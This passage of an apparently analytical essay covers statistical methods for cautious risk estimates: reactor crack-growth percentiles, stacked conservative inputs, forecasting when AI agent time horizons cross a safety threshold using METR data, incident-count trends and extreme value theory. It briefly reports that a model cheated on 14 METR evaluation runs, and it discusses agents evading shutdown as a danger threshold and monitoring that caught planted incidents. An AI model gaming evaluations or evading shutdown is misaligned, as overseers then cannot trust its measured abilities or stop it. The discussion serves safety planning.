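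The five incident costs in the first section, which ranged from $1,000 to $980,000, are an extreme example. A lognormal fitted to them has a 95th percentile of about $900,000, which is less than the largest cost. The tolerance bound for that percentile is about $970 million. That figure is too high to plan for, but it shows that five such incidents put almost no limit on the 95th percentile.

### Growth rates of cracks in reactors

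Nuclear engineers have had to choose a design value for a growth rate, a problem similar to forecasting when a rising AI capability will reach a threshold. Some metals in reactors develop stress corrosion cracks, which grow slowly when the metal is under tension in hot water. After finding a crack, engineers use a growth curve fitted to laboratory tests to estimate how long the plant can run before the crack becomes too deep. But growth rates differ widely between pieces of nominally the same metal.

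EPRI is a research institute funded largely by the electricity industry. For EPRI's *Materials Reliability Program* (2004), an international panel selected 77 measurements of crack growth from 19 nickel-alloy welds. The analysts adjusted for temperature, stress, alloy type and growth direction, then calculated one factor per weld for how fast its cracks grew compared with a typical weld. They fitted a lognormal distribution to the 19 factors and based the recommended curve on the 75th percentile, which was 1.49 times the median.

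This curve is the 75th percentile, which is the *median* of the upper half of the distribution, but EPRI described it as "the mean of the upper half of the distribution". The fitted distribution has a σ of about 0.59, so the mean of its upper half is 1.72, which is 15% above the recommended value and close to the 82nd percentile. EPRI's later *Materials Reliability Program* (2018) describes the curve correctly. The mistake didn't affect the curve, but it would mislead anyone who tried to reproduce it from the description alone.

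EPRI went above the median in 2004 because cracks in operating plants are not a random sample. Cracks tend to grow fast in welds where they start easily, so a weld with a known crack is probably worse than average. By 2018, EPRI had more than 440 measurements for one alloy and 530 for the related weld metals. It kept the 75th percentile because laboratories had tested only a small share of the material in use, and engineers usually don't know where a particular piece falls in the distribution. EPRI calls the result a "conservative best estimate" and states that it was never meant as an upper bound for all cracks. Under the formula for choosing a quantile, the 75th percentile is right if underestimating growth is three times as bad as overestimating it.

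Neither reason addresses the small number of welds in the 2004 data. The 1.49 is a point estimate of the 75th percentile, with no allowance for sampling error. The 95% upper confidence bound on that percentile, assuming no particular distribution, is 2.12, the second-largest factor among the 19 welds.

A Japanese committee chose the median for a comparable curve. Sato, Oumaya and colleagues explain the decision in *Technical Basis for JSME Code Case on Stress Corrosion Crack Growth Rates*, which concerns stainless steel pipes and follows the discovery of a crack at the Ohi 3 reactor in 2020. They started from an EPRI report that recommended the 75th percentile. The Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers (JSME) will use the 50th, partly for consistency with its existing curves for other alloys and partly because its rules already require the first follow-up inspection within one-tenth of the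 operating time that the calculation would allow.

That inspection rule provides far more protection than the choice of percentile. An inspection at one-tenth of the calculated time is early enough for any crack that grows up to ten times as fast as the median curve, because such a crack takes at least one-tenth of that time to reach its limit. If stainless steel varied as much as the 19 nickel-alloy welds, only about one weld in 20,000 would exceed that growth rate, though 19 welds are far too few to make such an extreme figure reliable. Moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile would raise the assumed growth rate by only about half. Similarly, an AI company that measures an agent's capabilities every month and can act on the results quickly has less need for a pessimistic growth rate than a company that measures them once a year.

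Any percentile also depends on which data the analyst pools. Akazawa, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Probabilistic Distribution of SCC Growth Rate for Work-Hardened Stainless Steel*, compared two sets of crack growth data. The first, from several laboratories and steel of varying hardness, had a σ of 0.523, while the second, from one laboratory and steel of a single hardness, had a σ of 0.102. At a typical stress, the medians differed by only about a quarter. But when they ran a million simulations of a cracked pipe with each distribution, the pipe took about five times as long with the second to reach a given small probability of failure.

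The wider distribution is more cautious, but whether it is the right one depends on what is known. Pooling data from harder and softer steel exaggerates engineers' uncertainty if they know how hard the steel in a pipe is, but the narrow distribution is too optimistic if they don't. The operator of the agent service faces the same question when deciding whether to pool calendar tasks with database tasks.

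### Stacking cautious inputs

Many risk estimates multiply several uncertain quantities. For a chemical, these might be the amount released, the amount people take in and the chance of cancer per unit of intake. Nichols and Zeckhauser object that slight caution about each one can make the final estimate absurdly high. If an assessor sets each of five factors at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. They cite an analysis of a dry-cleaning fluid in which two plausible values for each of only three factors gave estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

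Their more important objection is that stacking distorts priorities. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but the assessor overestimates A by a factor of 2 and B by a factor of 10. B then looks 2.5 times as dangerous as A. A regulator who acts on these estimates will control the wrong substance first, and if people replace B with A, the regulation will increase the harm.

When the EPA cut the amount of lead allowed in petrol in 1985, critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The estimate of the benzene risk used cautious assumptions throughout and extrapolated from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air. The lead estimate counted only effects that studies had documented at or near existing levels of exposure. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that comparing these unequally cautious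 estimates could have blocked a rule that might have prevented 5,000 deaths a year. The rule went ahead because the benzene risk was small even on the cautious estimate, and because further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene emissions overall.

Finkel accepts that uneven caution can distort priorities, but argues that critics exaggerate the effect of stacking. If each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that all five are too low at once is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. Some critics had taken this to be the chance that the final estimate is too low. But the final estimate can also be too low when one input is far too low and the others are only slightly too high.

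If three independent lognormal inputs have the same standard deviation σ on the log scale, and each is set at its 95th percentile, the logarithm of their product is 3 × 1.645σ above its median. The logarithms add, and the standard deviation of their sum is only √3 × σ, so the estimate is √3 × 1.645 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, at the 99.8th percentile. It has about a 1 in 500 chance of being too low, or about 1 in 8,500 with five inputs. The estimate is less extreme if the spreads are unequal, and it stays at the 95th percentile if the inputs are perfectly correlated.

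The overestimate can still be large. If σ is 1 for each of the three inputs, the stacked estimate is 139 times the median, whereas the true 95th percentile of the product is 17 times the median and the mean is 4.5 times. But when the distributions are very wide, the mean can exceed the 95th percentile. In Finkel's example, each of three inputs is uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the mean of the product is about four times its 95th percentile. Replacing the stacked estimate with a correctly calculated 95th percentile would then give a value well below the mean.

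The first of Finkel's two further replies is that caution in some steps may make up for steps that the assessment leaves out. For example, risk assessments at the time usually ignored that some people are much more susceptible to cancer than others. This possibility is a fair reason not to remove caution from one step at a time, but it's a poor reason to keep a margin of unknown size, because nobody can tell whether an accidental overestimate in one place matches an omission in another.

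The stronger reply is that best estimates from small samples can be very unstable. Finkel compares two animal experiments that differ by a single tumour. Their best estimates of the risk at a low dose differ by a factor of 174, but their upper confidence limits differ by only 25%. The same is true of incident logs. One incident in the agent's 200,000 tasks would raise the observed rate from zero to 5 per million, but the upper bound would rise only from 15 to 23.7 per million. Replacing bounds with best estimates could therefore distort priorities too, because one chance event might change how two systems rank.

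Nichols and Zeckhauser want assessors to report the range of possible risks with a probability for each, and want decisions to be based on the mean. Finkel also wants the whole distribution reported, but would let decision-makers choose openly how cautious to be. Both proposals remove hidden caution from the inputs. An assessor can do this by giving each input a realistic distribution, calculating the distribution of the final result, and only then choosing a quantile.

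The EPA's assessment of methylene chloride, a solvent, shows how much this can matter. In 1987 the agency cut its estimate of the chemical's potency by a factor of 8.8, after adopting a more detailed biological model with 46 parameters and using a single best estimate for each. Two government scientists, Portier and Kaplan, later ran the model 1,000 times, drawing random values for all 46 parameters from their plausible ranges. According to Finkel, the 95th percentile of their results was about 1.5 times the EPA's original estimate. An agency that wanted to stay at the 95th percentile would have raised its estimate rather than lowered it.

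Setting the quantile on the final result avoids stacking, but it can still skew priorities. Two hazards can have the same mean and very different 95th percentiles, so ranking them by the 95th percentile favours spending on the less understood one. Whether that makes people safer depends partly on whether the money would otherwise have gone to another risk. The National Academies chapter *Dealing with Uncertainty about Risk in Risk Management* concludes that conservatism is protective under some reasonable assumptions and not under others. I think it makes sense to compare and add up hazards by their means, if those are finite and reasonably well estimated, and to use an upper quantile to decide how much protection to build against any one hazard.

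The agent service's figure of 500 expected incidents is a stacked estimate, calculated by dividing one 95% bound by another after monitoring caught 10 of 20 planted incidents. If the operator instead gives both the detected failure rate and the share detected a uniform prior, and calculates the distribution of their ratio, the 95th percentile is about 320. Uncertainty left by the clean log accounts for nearly all of that figure, since fixing the detection rate at one-half would still give 300. The operator can therefore plan for about 180 fewer incidents with a 5% chance of underestimating the expected number, provided it is willing to defend the two priors and the assumption that they are independent.

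## Estimating the time until a threshold is crossed

The operator of the agent service also has to plan for agents becoming more capable. Suppose it has shown that its safeguards work for agents with a time horizon of up to 40 hours, measured at a 50% chance of success. Its current agent has a horizon of 5 hours. The operator wants to know how long it has to build stronger safeguards.

A quantity that starts at *H*₀ and grows by *r* doublings a year reaches *H*₀ × 2ʳᵗ after *t* years. Setting this equal to the threshold *L* and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the crossing time:

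*T* = log₂(*L*/*H*₀) / *r*

This is the number of doublings needed divided by the number of doublings per year. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings.

The operator can estimate the doubling rate from the trend in models released since 2023. In early 2026, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days over that period, or 2.79 times a year. At that rate, the agent completes the three doublings to 40 hours in 3/2.79 years, or 12.9 months. METR's 95% interval of 107 to 161 days implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 doublings a year, but it covers only random variation in the choice of tasks and the results of test runs. To allow for other errors, suppose the operator assumes that the rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year.

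| Percentile of the growth rate | Doublings per year | Months until 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.97 | 18.3 |
| 50th (also the mean) | 2.79 | 12.9 |
| 75th | 3.13 | 11.5 |
| 95th | 3.61 | 10.0 |
| 99th | 3.95 | 9.1 |

An operator that plans for the threshold to be crossed in 12.9 months has a 50% chance of being too late. Planning for 10.0 months instead reduces that chance to 5%.

### Why the average date is too late

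A faster rate always means an earlier crossing, so the 95th percentile of the rate gives the 5th percentile of the time to crossing. There is a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 3.61 doublings a year, and therefore a 5% chance that the threshold is crossed in less than 10.0 months.

When the growth rate is uncertain, calculating the crossing time from the mean rate underestimates the mean crossing time. Suppose the threshold is three doublings away and the rate is equally likely to be 2 or 4 doublings a year. The mean rate of 3 gives a crossing time of 12 months, but the two possible crossing times are 18 and 9 months, which average 13.5. The slower rate delays the crossing by 6 months relative to the mean rate, while the faster rate brings it forward by only 3. The crossing time is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the growth rate. This curve bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the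 mean of its values is higher than its value at the mean rate.

If the operator's distribution rules out rates close to zero, the mean crossing time is about 13.4 months. This is slightly later than 12.9 months, so it errs in the unsafe direction. An analyst who simulates thousands of crossing dates and reports their average makes this error without noticing.

If the rate can be close to zero, the mean crossing time is undefined. Halving the rate doubles the crossing time, so very low rates push the average up without limit. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, there would also be about a 1 in 380 chance that growth stops or reverses, in which case the threshold is never crossed and there is no crossing time to average. The 95th percentile of the rate would still give a usable answer of 8.1 months.

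### Why the expected level can be infinite

The operator could instead ask how capable agents will be on a given date. Here the mean errs towards fast growth, because a rate one doubling a year above average multiplies next year's level by two, while a rate one doubling below average only halves it. If the rate is normal with standard deviation σ, the mean level after *t* years is the median level multiplied by

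exp[(σ*t* ln 2)² / 2]

With σ = 0.5, the mean is 6% above the median after one year, 27% above it after two, and 406 times the median after ten. By then the mean is higher than the 95th percentile, which is 299 times the median.

This calculation assumes that the operator knows σ. If the operator must estimate both the mean and the standard deviation of the growth rate from a few years of data, the predictive distribution for next year's rate is a Student's *t* distribution. Very high rates are more probable under this distribution than under a normal one, and their probability falls more slowly than 2ʳ rises. The expected level is therefore infinite for any future date. The economist John Geweke described a version of this problem for expected utility in 2001, and Martin Weitzman used it in a 2009 argument about catastrophic climate change.

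The quantiles of the predicted horizon are finite even though its mean is infinite. Suppose the operator has five yearly growth rates with a mean of 2.79 doublings and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. The 95th percentile for next year's rate is then 3.96 doublings, which would take the horizon from 5 hours to 78. If the operator knew that these were the true mean and standard deviation, the figure would be 61 hours. The operator could make the mean finite by assuming a maximum possible horizon, but the answer would then depend mostly on the maximum it chose.

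### Errors that persist and errors that average out

The operator may be uncertain about the rate in two ways. Its estimate may be wrong by the same amount every year, or it may have the right average while the actual rate varies independently from year to year. A persistent error adds up in full, so after *t* years the standard deviation of the number of doublings is σ*t*. Independent yearly shocks partly cancel, so the standard deviation is only σ√*t*. The table shows how far the 95th percentile of the level lies above the median in each case, with σ = 0.5.

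| Years ahead | Persistent error | Independent yearly shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.8 | × 1.8 |
| 2 | × 3.1 | × 2.2 |
| 5 | × 17 | × 3.6 |
| 10 | × 299 | × 6.1 |

For a threshold three doublings away, the choice between assuming independent shocks and a persistent error makes little difference. For a threshold ten doublings away, the mean rate gives 43 months, and the cautious estimate is about 37 months with independent shocks but 33 with a persistent error.

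Time horizons look more like the persistent case. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These estimates fell each time, whereas independent shocks would usually scatter on both sides of the average. Three estimates are too few to prove much, however. If the rate of 2.79 doublings a year kept rising by about 0.7 each year, the increase between Greenblatt's 2024 and 2025 estimates, the operator's agent would reach 40 hours in 11.5 months instead of 12.9.

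The choice of starting year matters more than the sampling error. METR's data give a doubling time of 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. At those rates, three doublings take 19.4, 12.9 or 8.7 months. The 8.7-month estimate is earlier than the 99th percentile in the operator's table, even with the wider standard deviation.

### METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

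In November 2025, METR used this kind of extrapolation to set an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might achieve over the following six months, and so judge whether OpenAI could soon develop dangerous models. It had measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's coding model, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR began with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It samples by family because tasks in one family are similar, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. From each resampled dataset, METR calculated the new model's horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past few years. Estimating the two together keeps them consistent, since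 a harder set of tasks lowers every model's horizon.

METR then extrapolated from each sample's horizon at that sample's growth rate. It set the starting point 60 days earlier because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally for some time. Plain-text copies of the report show "604 days" because a footnote number has run into the figure. The footnote gives 60 days, and 604 would not fit the result because, at a seven-month doubling time, it would put even the central projection at nearly 40 hours by April 2026.

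For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Starting from the point estimate with the same 60-day shift, a seven-month doubling time gives about 5.6 hours by mid-April, and a four-month doubling time gives about 8.8 hours.

METR thought most other reasonable versions of the calculation would probably give an upper bound below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its limit. It judged that agents with a 20-hour horizon would still be too unreliable to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive on their own while evading shutdown. This was partly because the horizon for 80% success is about a quarter as long, and because agents had done worse in real settings than on benchmarks. METR did not state how long a horizon would be dangerous.

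An assessor with a definite threshold could use the same set of curves to find the cautious crossing date, which is the first date on which the 97.5th percentile reaches the threshold. If that date is later than April, the upper bound stays below the threshold until April, and vice versa.

The 2.5% chance of error covers only what the bootstrap resamples, which leaves out decisions about scoring. METR counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, and it found seven tasks that seemed faulty. Counting the cheating runs as successes and removing the faulty tasks would have raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. The top of that interval is above the bound for April, even though the model already existed. METR had good reason to disqualify the cheating, but scoring decisions can change the estimate as much as months of growth. METR's projection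 is also conditional on no sudden break in the trend, a possibility that a later section examines.

### One developer or the whole field

The bound held for every OpenAI model that METR had measured by 20 March 2026. On that date, the longest horizon on METR's list was 11 hours 59 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These measurements can't show whether the bound held for models OpenAI had not released.

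METR's bound on OpenAI's models for April 2026, 13 hours 25 minutes, did not hold for the whole field. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that month, and an early version had a horizon of at least 16 hours when it was added to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May. This doesn't contradict METR's projection, which started from an OpenAI model and used OpenAI's growth rate, but anyone who read the figure as a limit on AI in general would have been wrong within six months.

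Even if METR had calculated a separate bound for each developer, the chance that all the bounds held would have been lower than the chance that any particular one did. If each of four developers independently has a 2.5% chance of exceeding its bound, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%. To reduce that overall chance to 2.5%, each bound would have to be at about the 99.4th percentile. A simpler approach is to fit the trend to the record-holding model at each date and start from the current record.

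The bound the operator needs depends on what its safeguards are for. If they are meant to contain its own agent, which runs on one company's models, a bound for that company is enough. If they are meant to keep out attackers, who can use any model they can get, the operator needs a bound for the whole field.

### Measuring the starting point

An error in the current horizon shifts the estimated crossing date by the same amount however distant the threshold is. At 2.79 doublings a year, one doubling takes 4.3 months, so if the agent's true horizon is 10 hours instead of 5, the crossing comes 4.3 months earlier. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more for more distant thresholds.

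METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve for each model. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this fit. A penalty term meant to stabilise the calculation had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about six weeks of growth.

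Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in early 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models had not changed. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. For a threshold three doublings away, the revision shortened the estimated time to crossing from 16.3 months to 12.9. METR thinks the new tasks are better but come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the change comes from measuring something slightly different.

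METR tried several other reasonable ways to analyse the same results, and most of them lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it from 12 hours to about 7. Changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes reduced it to 9 hours, even though this improved the model's record, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to explain a few failures on easy tasks. These results suggest that the published horizons are more likely to be too long than too short, which is the cautious direction for forecasting when agents will become dangerous.

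METR times the people who complete each task but largely ignores those who fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts instead raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or 5.2 months, whereas a 10% error in the doubling time changes a 12.9-month forecast by only about 1.3 months. For thresholds fewer than about 12 doublings away, the starting horizon is therefore a larger source of error than the doubling time.

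The operator can account for both uncertainty in the starting horizon and unreleased models. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about 5 hours, runs from roughly half the estimate to twice it. If the operator assumes the starting horizon is uncertain by a factor of 2, independently of the error in the rate, the cautious estimate of the time to crossing falls from 10.0 months to 8.5. Allowing another 60 days for unreleased models, as METR did, reduces it to 6.5 months, half of what the simple formula gave.

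Measurement becomes much harder when models can do nearly all the tasks. METR's 2026 set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. When that model came out in February 2026, a cautious assessor therefore couldn't rule out that a model had already crossed a 40-hour threshold. An analyst who enters "at least 16 hours" into a trend as exactly 16 also underestimates growth and predicts the crossing too late.

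### The trend in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sets out METR's position as of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that the exponential trend continues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

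These figures provide a rough test of the operator's forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 5 hours, came out in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about 40 hours, was available by September 2026, ten months later. The mean rate would have put the crossing at 12.9 months, and the 95th percentile at 10.0. An operator that had planned for the mean would have been about three months late, though this is only one case and the comparison uses different sets of tasks.

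A doubling time of 3.6 months is the same as tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's revision early in the year, had already estimated a tenfold rate, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November 2026.

Growth may be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80% of the speed-up due to the use of AI in research. If the operator's rate of 2.79 doublings a year increased by the same factors, three doublings would take 9.9 months at the low end, 6.5 at the central estimate and 4.3 at the high end. Outsiders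 can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also warned that its index covers only tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the improvement.

Forecasters have underestimated a related measure by more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model's time horizon, the length of task it can do without writing out its reasoning, was probably already 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had made a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A median forecast should be too low half the time, but a model reaching the end-of-decade level within months suggests that the forecast trend itself was wrong.

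Horizons on real work are much shorter than on benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A METR-style curve through the middle of each range puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. At that rate, about 2.4 doublings a year, the horizon would reach 40 hours in another 21 months. Both the level and the rate are very uncertain, since researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

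*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts should rely on data from real work instead of benchmarks. This argument is strong for an assessor predicting the economic effects of AI, but weaker for the operator, because some dangerous tasks resemble benchmark tasks. Breaking into a computer, for instance, has a clear goal and gives immediate feedback. An operator that uses the longer benchmark horizon will be early if real work is the better guide. One that uses the shorter horizon from real work will be more than a year late if the benchmark is the better guide.

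### Trends in incident counts

Analysts can fit the same exponential curve to incidents. The usual method is Poisson regression, which treats each period's count as Poisson and assumes that the logarithm of its expected value changes steadily over time. If exposure also changes, the analyst has to include it:

ln(expected incidents) = ln(exposure) + *a* + *b* × time

Here, *b* is the growth rate of incidents per unit of exposure.

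Suppose the agent service ran its 200,000 tasks over three quarters (40,000, 60,000 and 100,000), and the operator recorded 8, 12 and 20 minor incidents. The count grew by an average of 58% a quarter, but the rate stayed at 200 per million tasks. If the support team can handle 100 minor incidents a quarter, extrapolating the count suggests that the team will reach its limit in about 10 months. But the operator plans to run 10 million tasks next year, or 2.5 million a quarter. At the current rate, that would mean 500 minor incidents in the first quarter. When the operator knows how many tasks it will run, it should multiply that number by the incident rate instead of extrapolating the count.

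Public databases have no such exposure figure, so the trend in their totals can only forecast how many incidents they will record. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months. If both counts were Poisson, the 95% interval for annual growth would be 32% to 83%, and the central forecast for 2026 would be 562 incidents.

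That interval is too narrow, because the counts vary by more than the Poisson distribution allows. They may rise when editors work through a backlog, for example, or fall when the press loses interest in a topic. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by raising the variance from *m*, the expected count, to *m* + α*m*². If reporting varies by about 20% from year to year, α is 0.04, and the standard deviation of a count with an expected value of 562 rises from 24 to about 115. The forecaster can't estimate α from two annual counts, and has to use a longer record or assume a value.

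### Why fewer disengagements did not show that cars were safe

The best-known trend of this kind in AI safety is in disengagements, which occur when a human test driver takes over from a driverless car. California required companies to report them each year, and the rate per mile fell. Zhao and colleagues analysed 51 months of Waymo's reports, covering 528 disengagements, and estimated that by the end of that period the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

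They warn that treating this trend as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. Disengagements depend on the driver as well as the car. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. Disengagements would then fall partly because drivers had become less attentive. A company that wants a better figure could also focus on reducing disengagements instead of crashes.

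Companies also counted disengagements, but the outcome that mattered was deaths. US drivers had one death per 92 million miles in 2013, about 12,000 times the distance between Waymo's disengagements. As with near misses, an analyst can infer deaths from disengagements only if the ratio between the two is stable, but improvements may remove the common, harmless disengagements first and leave the dangerous ones. The trend also can't show that the latest update was safe, as an earlier section explained.

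Zhao and colleagues still consider such forecasts useful for planning tests. A company can use them to estimate how many disengagements it will have next month, and it will soon find out whether the estimate was right.

### Checking a forecast's coverage

Zhao and colleagues forecast Waymo's disengagements using software reliability growth models, which predict how long a program will run before its next failure while its developers keep fixing faults. The models produced different forecasts, and their assumptions gave no good reason to prefer one, so Zhao and colleagues checked how accurate each model's past forecasts had been.

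Before each disengagement, a model gave a probability distribution for the number of miles until it happened. The calibration check used the probability that the model had given to the actual distance or a shorter one. If a model is well calibrated, a tenth of these probabilities will be below 0.1 and half will be below 0.5. Too many low values mean that disengagements tended to happen sooner than the model predicted, so it was too optimistic.

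Most of the models were clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated them, using each model's past errors to adjust its next forecast. For example, if half of the actual distances fell below a model's 30th percentile, the analyst would treat that percentile as the median. This removed much of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together.

A forecaster can test forecasts of annual incident counts in a similar way. They fit the model to data up to 2021, forecast the 2022 count and check whether the actual count falls within the interval, then repeat this for each later year. They should use the database as it stood when each forecast would have been made, because editors keep adding old incidents. If these are 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the actual count.

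A few years are not enough for this test. Intervals that contain the actual count only 60% of the time have a 22% chance of containing it three years in a row. If a forecaster widens the intervals until all three counts fit, those counts no longer test the intervals. Showing with 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row. METR had the same difficulty with its bound for OpenAI, because it had been making forward projections for only eight months when it published the bound.

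The agent service can build a forecasting record faster by forecasting its minor incidents every month. For a conservative estimate, the operator mainly needs to check how often the count exceeds the forecast's upper limit. If the 95% limits are correct and the errors are independent, it should expect this in one month out of 20. If it happens in four or more months out of 20, which would occur less than 2% of the time under those assumptions, the operator should widen its limits before using the same method to forecast anything more serious.

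## Estimating harms worse than any yet recorded

The operator of the agent service also needs to know how much its incidents could cost. The average cost of past incidents can be a badly wrong estimate when a few events cause most of the harm.

Suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the other one costs $10 million, so the true mean is about $11,000. An operator that has recorded 100 incidents has about a 90% chance of having seen no expensive ones. Its average is then $1,000, about one-eleventh of the true mean. If it has seen one, its average is about $101,000, roughly nine times the true mean. These errors cancel out over many operators, so statisticians call the sample mean unbiased, but about nine operators in ten will underestimate the true mean.

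The same problem affects estimates of deaths in war. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) fitted a curve to the largest death tolls and calculated the mean from the curve. At low thresholds, this mean was almost three times the average of the recorded tolls, and in one version of the analysis up to 7.5 times. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends calculating the mean this way, instead of using the sample average, whenever losses follow a Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy tails.

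### Losses above a threshold

Extreme value theory is the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. The version most useful here sets aside ordinary losses and models only the amounts by which the others exceed a high threshold *u*. As *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) explains, a theorem from the 1970s shows that for a very wide class of distributions, these excesses come to follow one family of curves as the threshold rises. This family is the *generalized Pareto distribution*. Under it, the chance that a loss above *u* also exceeds some larger value *x* is

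[1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess. The shape ξ sets how quickly larger losses become rarer:

- If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum, at *u* − σ/ξ.
- If ξ is zero, the excesses follow an exponential distribution, so each further increase of σ cuts the probability by the same factor.
- If ξ is positive, losses have no maximum. Far out in the tail, doubling the size of a loss makes it a quarter as likely when ξ is 0.5, and half as likely when ξ is 1.

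The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1, and infinite when ξ is 1 or more. At a shape of 1, the probability of exceeding a very large loss is half the probability of exceeding a loss half that size. Losses between $200 million and $400 million therefore add as much to the mean as losses between $100 million and $200 million, and each further doubling of the range adds the same amount again. The average of the recorded losses is still finite, but it does not converge as more losses are recorded, because occasionally a new loss is large enough to raise it sharply.

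To extrapolate, the assessor also needs the share of all events that exceed the threshold, φ. The loss that a share *p* of all events exceeds is

*x* = *u* + (σ/ξ) × [(φ/*p*)^ξ − 1]

Suppose the threshold and scale are both 1, and 1 event in 100 exceeds the threshold. For the loss that 1 event in a million exceeds, φ/*p* is 0.01/0.000001 = 10,000. With a shape of 0.5, that loss is 1 + 2 × (100 − 1) = 199.

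| Shape | Mean loss above the threshold | Loss exceeded by 1 event in 1,000 | Loss exceeded by 1 event in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.3 | 199 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 901 |
| 1 | Infinite | 10 | 10,000 |

If one unit is $100,000, the one-in-a-million incident costs about $5 million, $20 million or $90 million under the first three shapes. Those shapes give similar estimates for the 1-in-1,000 incident, where an assessor might have data, but for the one-in-a-million incident the highest estimate is 18 times the lowest.

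The operator can combine this with its bound on the number of incidents. If the agent has 150 incidents next year, and 1 incident in 15,000 exceeds a given loss, there is about a 1% chance that at least one incident that year will exceed it. With the first three shapes, that loss is about $1.3 million, $2.3 million and $4.7 million respectively. This calculation assumes that the number of incidents and their size are unrelated. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory* warns that periods of stress can make incidents both more frequent and more costly, which makes the yearly total more extreme than the calculation implies.

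### How little 20 large losses reveal

Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, estimates the shape ξ with a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of losses above the threshold. With 20 losses and an estimated shape of 0.5, the standard error is 0.34 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 1.16. The lower end implies that losses can exceed the threshold by at most about six times the scale, while the upper end implies that their mean is infinite.

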